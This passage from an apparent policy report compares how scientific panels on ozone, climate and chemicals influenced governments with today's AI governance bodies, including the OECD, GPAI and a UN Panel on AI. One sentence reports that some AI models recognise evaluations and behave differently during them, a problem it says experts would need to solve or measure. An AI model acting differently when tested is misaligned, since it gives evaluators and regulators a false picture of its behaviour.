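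Litfin's approach explains why negotiations continued even as the estimate of ozone loss fell. It also fits the final cut of 50 per cent, which lay between the American and European positions. No scientific finding pointed to that figure, which was well short of 85 per cent. Litfin thought that the ozone hole had mattered despite its official exclusion, because it made precaution seem sensible. That is probably right, but claims about framing are hard to test because a scholar can always say afterwards that the winning side's framing prevailed.

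Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) focuses more on how experts organised their assessments. Before 1986, each side could find support in national reviews. An international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, with about 150 scientists, then gave governments a single statement of what researchers knew, which made it difficult for any delegation to claim that continued growth in CFC use was harmless.

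Parson thought that the Protocol's technical panels mattered even more after 1987. The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years, using advice from expert panels on science, environmental effects and technology. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. Earlier attempts to judge which uses industry could give up had gone badly, because companies had most of the information and strong reasons to say that change was impossible. Once limits were in force, CFC users needed substitutes and the companies developing them wanted customers, so engineers on both sides had reasons to share what they knew.

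In 1989 the technology panel reported that the world could cut its use of the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. A year later governments agreed to end their use by then. The experts on halons, which are gases used to fight fires, found that tests, training and leaks released much more gas than firefighting did. Rich countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994, much sooner than most people had thought possible in 1987.

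This is the strongest evidence in any of the ozone accounts that experts changed particular decisions. An engineer who has tried cleaning circuit boards without CFCs can judge whether a factory could do it, which a minister can't do from atmospheric chemistry. But Parson's explanation doesn't account for everything. In March 1988 another NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The same month, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments would very likely have tightened the treaty without the technology panels, but the panels probably affected how quickly they did so and which uses they allowed to continue.

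The three accounts conflict less than their authors suggest, because each best explains a different period. Haas is most convincing on how the American position formed, Litfin on the bargain of 1987, and Parson on what followed. Parson's account is the most useful to anyone designing an expert body, since governments can create a technical panel far more easily than they can create a community of like-minded scientists.

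### The panel agreed in 2025

Chemicals and pollution now also have an equivalent of the IPCC. In June 2025, governments meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. The UN Environment Assembly called for it in March 2022, and negotiators missed their original deadline of the end of 2024. The panel is supposed to look for emerging threats, assess research, share information and help poorer countries build expertise. It is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt.

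Governments left many of the chemicals panel's detailed procedures to its first plenary, which they scheduled for February 2026 in Geneva. The panel hasn't yet published an assessment, so ministries have had no findings to accept or reject. The UN Panel on AI, created two months later, has already published a report and a brief. This is partly because governments control the chemicals panel's work programme and must approve its main findings, whereas the AI panel's members can publish without government approval.

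The new panel will not replace the Stockholm committee. It may be able to warn governments about a chemical years before anyone proposes a ban, but only the committee advises a conference that can ban it.

### Which AI outputs resemble a test guideline

A test guideline is precise enough for two laboratories to follow it and get nearly the same result, and governments have agreed beforehand to accept that result. Few of the AI networks' products are that precise, and governments have not agreed beforehand to accept the results of any of them.

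| AI output | Nearest equivalent in chemicals policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | None | Two governments can follow them and do opposite things |
| OECD definition of an AI system | Agreed description of which substances a rule covers | Legislatures can change the wording or its meaning |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Standard application form for pesticides | No regulator has to accept it in place of its own form |
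| UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach | Stockholm committee's risk profile | No conference then has to decide on a ban |
| EU code of practice on AI-generated content | Advice from the ozone technology panels | A European body organised it, for a single law |
| Government tests of advanced AI models | Test method that laboratories have yet to validate | Other governments have no duty to accept the results |

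The Hiroshima framework is the most promising output that the OECD already manages. The OECD's standard format lets a pesticide company prepare an application for a second country at 30 per cent of the cost of the first, compared with 60 per cent without it. AI companies could save money in the same way if several regulators accepted one Hiroshima report. For now, companies write the report voluntarily as an extra document, and its descriptions of safety work are much looser than laboratory data.

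The EU code's drafters had to decide which detection methods were good enough to require, a task similar to the one Parson described. AI companies took part in the drafting and knew that the legal duty was coming, so they had some reason to explain what they could do, but also a reason to make detection sound difficult.

Tests of AI models come closest to a guideline in substance. A government institute can give a model a fixed set of tasks, record what it does and publish the method. Institutes from several countries have run joint tests, a step roughly comparable to chemists comparing results between laboratories.

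But a chemical stays the same while regulators debate it, whereas within months a new AI model may replace the one they tested. Developers may also have trained a model on the test questions. Models such as GPT-6.2 Astra often identify a situation as a possible test, and some behave differently when they do, a problem that toxicologists don't face when they test chemicals on cornea cells. Experts would need to solve this problem, or at least measure how much it distorts the results, before a government could safely promise to accept another country's findings.

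National laws also helped the chemicals programme. Governments had already begun to demand data from companies, so companies wanted each government to accept data produced for the others. The EU now requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. If other large markets required similar evaluations but with incompatible methods, AI companies would have the same reason to ask for a common test as pesticide manufacturers had in 1981.

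## Which design features go with influence

The climate, chemicals and ozone bodies have changed what governments do more clearly than any AI network has. They also had treaties or binding decisions to work with, several decades to succeed, and often narrower questions. Comparing the bodies feature by feature suggests which of these advantages an AI body could copy, but not how much each one mattered.

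### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A well-known account of why some assessments matter comes from a research programme that studied environmental cases, from climate change to water management. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the opening chapter of a book they edited with Nancy Dickson, concluded that the people who might use an assessment must judge it to be three things:

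- Salient: relevant to a decision they face. A farmer who is deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, not just how much will fall.
- Credible: scientifically sound. Few ministers can check the science, so they tend to go by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.
- Legitimate: the product of a fair process that took account of their interests.

A serious failing in salience, credibility or legitimacy can ruin an assessment that does well on the other two. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its scientists had asked, and they largely ignored it.

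A design choice that improves an expert body's relevance, credibility or fairness can easily weaken one of the others. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant, but critics can say that politics has biased the science. If the experts keep officials out, they may answer questions that no ministry is asking. Including more countries and interests makes the process fairer, but it may also reframe the problem in a way that some of the intended readers can't use.

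The OECD and the UN made nearly opposite choices about government involvement. Officials sit in the OECD's AI groups and approve their output, which keeps the work relevant but makes its independence doubtful. The UN Panel publishes without anyone's approval, so governments can't weaken its findings, but they also have less reason to care about them.

The need for consensus can also lead a panel to understate its members' concerns. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly in June that when forty scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". She called the coming report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

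Careful timing can reduce these conflicts. Cash and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups that helped set the agenda, then used a more selective group of experts for the analysis. Two qualities can also improve together. If the IPCC had listened to India's objection about Himalayan glaciers, its report would have been more accurate and fairer to India.

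Users judge all three qualities for themselves, so the same body can satisfy one government but not another. Governments disagreed, for example, about the UN Panel's broad membership. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the June meeting that the group had supported the Panel as a representative body. The United States saw the same breadth as a danger. According to the Inquirer, an American diplomat said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

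The framework is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Clark and colleagues said they were exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses, and they considered the three qualities necessary but not sufficient. They didn't say how much of each quality an assessment needs, so a researcher who knows that an assessment failed can always conclude that it lacked enough of one of them. Some of the book's own case studies emphasize politics more. Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to the changing political context, not to changes in the assessments.

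Policymakers may not think in these terms either. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study based on more than 70 interviews about urban water, argues that the three qualities mainly reflect scientists' concerns. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing are close to what Cash and colleagues mean by salience, so the two frameworks differ less than they appear to. But the study suggests that expert bodies worry too much about their scientific reputation and too little about whether officials can use the results when they need them.

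### Six bodies compared

Nobody seems to have published a study asking officials in many countries how salient, credible and legitimate they find the AI networks. The next best approach is to compare features that outsiders can see. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that institutions achieve enough of each quality through their rules on participation, framing, scope and content. The table covers some of those rules, along with money, speed and what happens to the finished work.

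| Body | Direct line to a deciding body | Binding rule that uses the output | Narrow technical product | Government ownership | Independence | Secure funding | Speed | Membership | Highest level of influence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI work | Yes: OECD Council | No OECD rule, though some laws copy the definition | Mostly no | High | Low | Mostly | About eight months for the Principles | 38 members, 49 adherents | Wording, with a modest effect on one decision |
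| GPAI before the merger | No | No | Some | Low, except for two founders | Medium | No | Varied by project | 29 members | Attention, possibly a decision |
| UN Panel | No | No | No | Low | High from governments, disputed for industry | No | Yearly, with briefs in about two months | 40 experts advising all UN members | Attention |
| IPCC | Yes: members of the climate convention | Yes, for counting emissions | Inventory guidelines only | High | Medium | No | Five to seven years | Nearly all countries | Decision |
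| OECD chemicals testing | Yes: OECD Council | Yes | Yes | High | Low | Mostly | Usually years | 38 members and 7 others | Organisation, and some decisions |
| Ozone panels | Yes: members of the Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, for the technology panels | High | Medium | Partly | Four years or less | Nearly all countries | Decision |

Many of these grades are rough. For example, "medium" independence covers both the IPCC, where governments approve a summary that scientists wrote, and the ozone panels, where many of the engineers worked for companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals.

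### What the stronger cases share

The evidence of influence is strongest for the IPCC, the chemicals experts and the ozone panels. Binding rules use at least part of the output of all three, which isn't true of any of the AI bodies. All three also report directly to a body that can make decisions. The OECD's AI experts do too, so reporting directly doesn't seem to be enough when that body only issues recommendations.

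The most useful comparison is between the OECD's AI work and its chemicals work, because both serve the same Council, have broadly similar members and funding, and have national delegates approve their texts. The main things the chemicals work has and the AI work lacks are a binding Decision and precise guidelines. These two features probably depend on each other, since governments could hardly promise to accept a test's results if each laboratory could run it differently.

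Governments have to use the IPCC's methods for counting emissions, but the influence of its assessments depends much more on who takes them up in each country, as Britain's Climate Change Committee did.

Government ownership is high in all the stronger cases, and it may well be necessary, since governments rarely bind themselves to use work they had no part in commissioning. It's clearly not sufficient, because governments own the OECD's AI work just as fully, and that isn't one of the stronger cases. Ownership was worst in GPAI, where only two governments felt that the network belonged to them.

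Secure funding matters less than one might expect. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions. In 2025 its trust fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, according to a secretariat paper for members (IPCC, 2026). If contributions stayed at that level and spending followed the usual pattern, the fund would run out by the end of 2028. The Pacific news service PINA later reported that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived. Governments have since settled their budget dispute, but contributions are still voluntary.

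The sums are tiny by government standards. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* put the funding gap left by the United States at $2 million, which five or six other countries could fill for less than $500,000 each. But the IPCC did its most influential work before this shortage, so its record doesn't show that a body can lose half its income without harm.

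Independence and speed are even less closely associated with influence. The chemicals and ozone experts had influence despite their ties to governments and companies. The IPCC is the slowest body in the table, and the UN Panel is one of the fastest. Speed probably matters more for AI because the field changes within months, but a fast report is still easy to ignore if nobody has to act on it.

Universal membership isn't essential either. The chemicals system works with 45 countries because they include most of the markets that chemical companies care about. The IPCC has continued its work since the United States withdrew, and Inside Climate News reported in the spring that about 50 Americans were still among its authors and reviewers. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) suggested that European countries and China could play a bigger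 part.

GPAI's detector proposal doesn't fit this pattern well. If it did help to extend the EU's marking duty to text, a body with no direct line, no binding rule and unreliable funding affected a costly decision. GPAI did have a specific rule to propose, some famous supporters and a parliament already writing a law. Experts with these advantages may not need much of an institution. But a government designing a permanent body can't count on them, because it doesn't control when a legislature will be looking for ideas.

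### Why six cases can't prove a cause

Six cases chosen by hand can produce a neat pattern by luck. Suppose that three bodies are strong and three are weak, and that a feature is present in three of the six at random. There are 20 ways to pick three bodies out of six, so the chance that the feature picks out exactly the strong ones is 1 in 20. The table has eight design columns. If all eight were independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is:

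1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Real design features aren't independent or evenly split, so this is only an illustration. Still, a one-in-three chance that noise alone would produce a perfect match is a good reason not to read too much into the column on binding rules.

Age and subject matter, which are not in the table, match the pattern just as well. The three stronger bodies all began work more than thirty years ago, and the three AI bodies are all less than ten years old. Age is probably not the main explanation, because governments acted on the ozone technology panel's first report within about a year. Subject matter is harder to rule out. The stronger bodies all deal with physical or biological systems, where Cross's review found that experts do better anyway, while AI policy is largely about how people and companies behave.

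The cases are also famous because they worked. Scholars have written far more about the ozone treaty than about committees that met for a decade and changed nothing. A fair sample would include expert bodies that had direct access to decision-makers and a binding rule but still failed. The Rotterdam Convention's experts are one candidate, since governments have repeatedly refused to list chemicals that met all the criteria.

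The most serious problem is that governments choose the design. In 1981 they agreed to bind themselves on chemical test data because their own companies wanted it and they gave up little. In 2025 they disagreed about AI and created a panel whose findings bind nobody. If governments choose strong designs for easy problems, then the design and the influence have a common cause, and giving the UN Panel the ozone panels' rules might achieve very little. It could even backfire. Governments have fought over the timetable for the IPCC's next reports partly because those reports are meant to inform a formal review of what governments have done.

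This objection also partly applies to the comparison within the OECD, since chemicals testing was an easier problem for the same governments. Comparing one body before and after a change in its design would be a better test. GPAI gained a direct line and steadier funding in 2024. If those two features matter much, national policies should start to draw on its work more than they did before the merger. There has been no clear example in the first two years, which is mild evidence that GPAI still lacks some other feature that matters.

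### Build on what exists

Brookings wanted governments to use or adapt an existing body and guarantee it at least $5–7 million a year for five years. It based this on the idea of a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Small groups of like-minded countries can agree quickly, and larger groups can adopt the result later, as the G20 did with the OECD's AI Principles. On this view, the UN should bring the existing networks together rather than try to run everything itself.

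The budget looks about right, since the IPCC's trust fund spent a similar amount in 2025 and the OECD's chemicals programme costs only a little more. Brookings also warned that a body without public money will end up asking technology companies or rich governments for funds, and that those funds come with conditions.

Members of an existing body would keep their vetoes even if it had a guaranteed budget. At the OECD, the money would pay for better reports and steadier staff, but national delegates would still approve the texts. Funding was one of GPAI's problems, but the OECD's AI work has had fairly stable funding and has mostly influenced wording.

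Unlike any other AI body, the OECD Council can bind its members, as it did on chemicals. If government institutes ever develop precise enough tests of AI models, the OECD would be the obvious place for countries to agree to accept one another's results. Such an agreement would help with a narrow set of technical questions, but it wouldn't help much with China, which is outside the OECD and develops many of the leading open models.

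### An IPCC for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to assess what advanced systems can do, how people might misuse them and how countries could share the benefits. Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and several people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper mainly argued that governments may need to act on some risks before any harm occurs, and that they will find it hard to act together while experts give them conflicting accounts of where the technology is going.

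They wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers with national interests to defend, but noted that the commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy was the main concern. These two ideas reflect the usual conflict between credibility and legitimacy.

Ho and colleagues themselves made the best case against the commission. The IPCC's assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI, and the field was not mature enough to protect its experts from political pressure. A commission with members from every region might therefore agree on little. They thought less formal scientific panels might cope better with the pace of change.

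The UN Panel is a partial test of this worry, and the early result is better than feared. Bengio said most members attended two or three meetings a week, and the panel finished a preliminary report within five months of its appointment. Ressa said the members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. But a consensus report is likely to contain the least about the questions that most divide AI researchers, such as the risk of losing control of AI systems, and those are probably the questions ministers most want answered.

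A scientific commission would also lack any means of making governments act. Ho and colleagues proposed a separate organisation for that, which would set safety standards and might monitor whether countries follow them. They pointed to civil aviation, where states refuse entry to flights from countries that lack international certification, and suggested that governments could similarly restrict imports of AI. Such restrictions would create the kind of binding rule that the AI bodies lack. But the countries with the leading AI companies would first have to accept a common standard, and the United States has rejected centralised international control.

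### Keep assessment apart from negotiation

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), assigns the Panel's members to assess research and leaves policy to the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year. A government that dislikes a finding can't negotiate its wording, and it has less reason to try because the finding doesn't commit it to anything.

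Governments also wanted distance from UN officials. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explained that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes give self-serving advice. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical support.

The main danger is still that governments will ignore findings they had no part in producing, as Oweke worried. Comparison with the other bodies supports his concern, since no minister has to read or reply to the UN Panel's report.

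The Panel is distant from governments but not independent of everyone. The resolution provides for a secretariat "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. At the June briefing, Bengio asked for money for more in-person meetings. Contributions must be public. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest and members must keep doing so, but the resolution doesn't say that anyone will publish these disclosures. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Accusations like this are more dangerous for the Panel than for the OECD, because the Panel has little to rely on except its reputation, while the OECD's work has governments' approval even when its independence is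 in doubt.

A partial separation would probably work better. Governments could choose some of the questions and promise to respond to the answers, while the experts kept control of the text. Britain's climate committee and the ozone panels work roughly this way. Governments might avoid awkward questions, so the experts would also need to be free to choose subjects themselves, as the UN Panel did when it wrote about the Hugging Face breach.

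The resolution leaves some room for such a change. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. Governments could use that review to require a formal response to each report, or let the Panel lapse.
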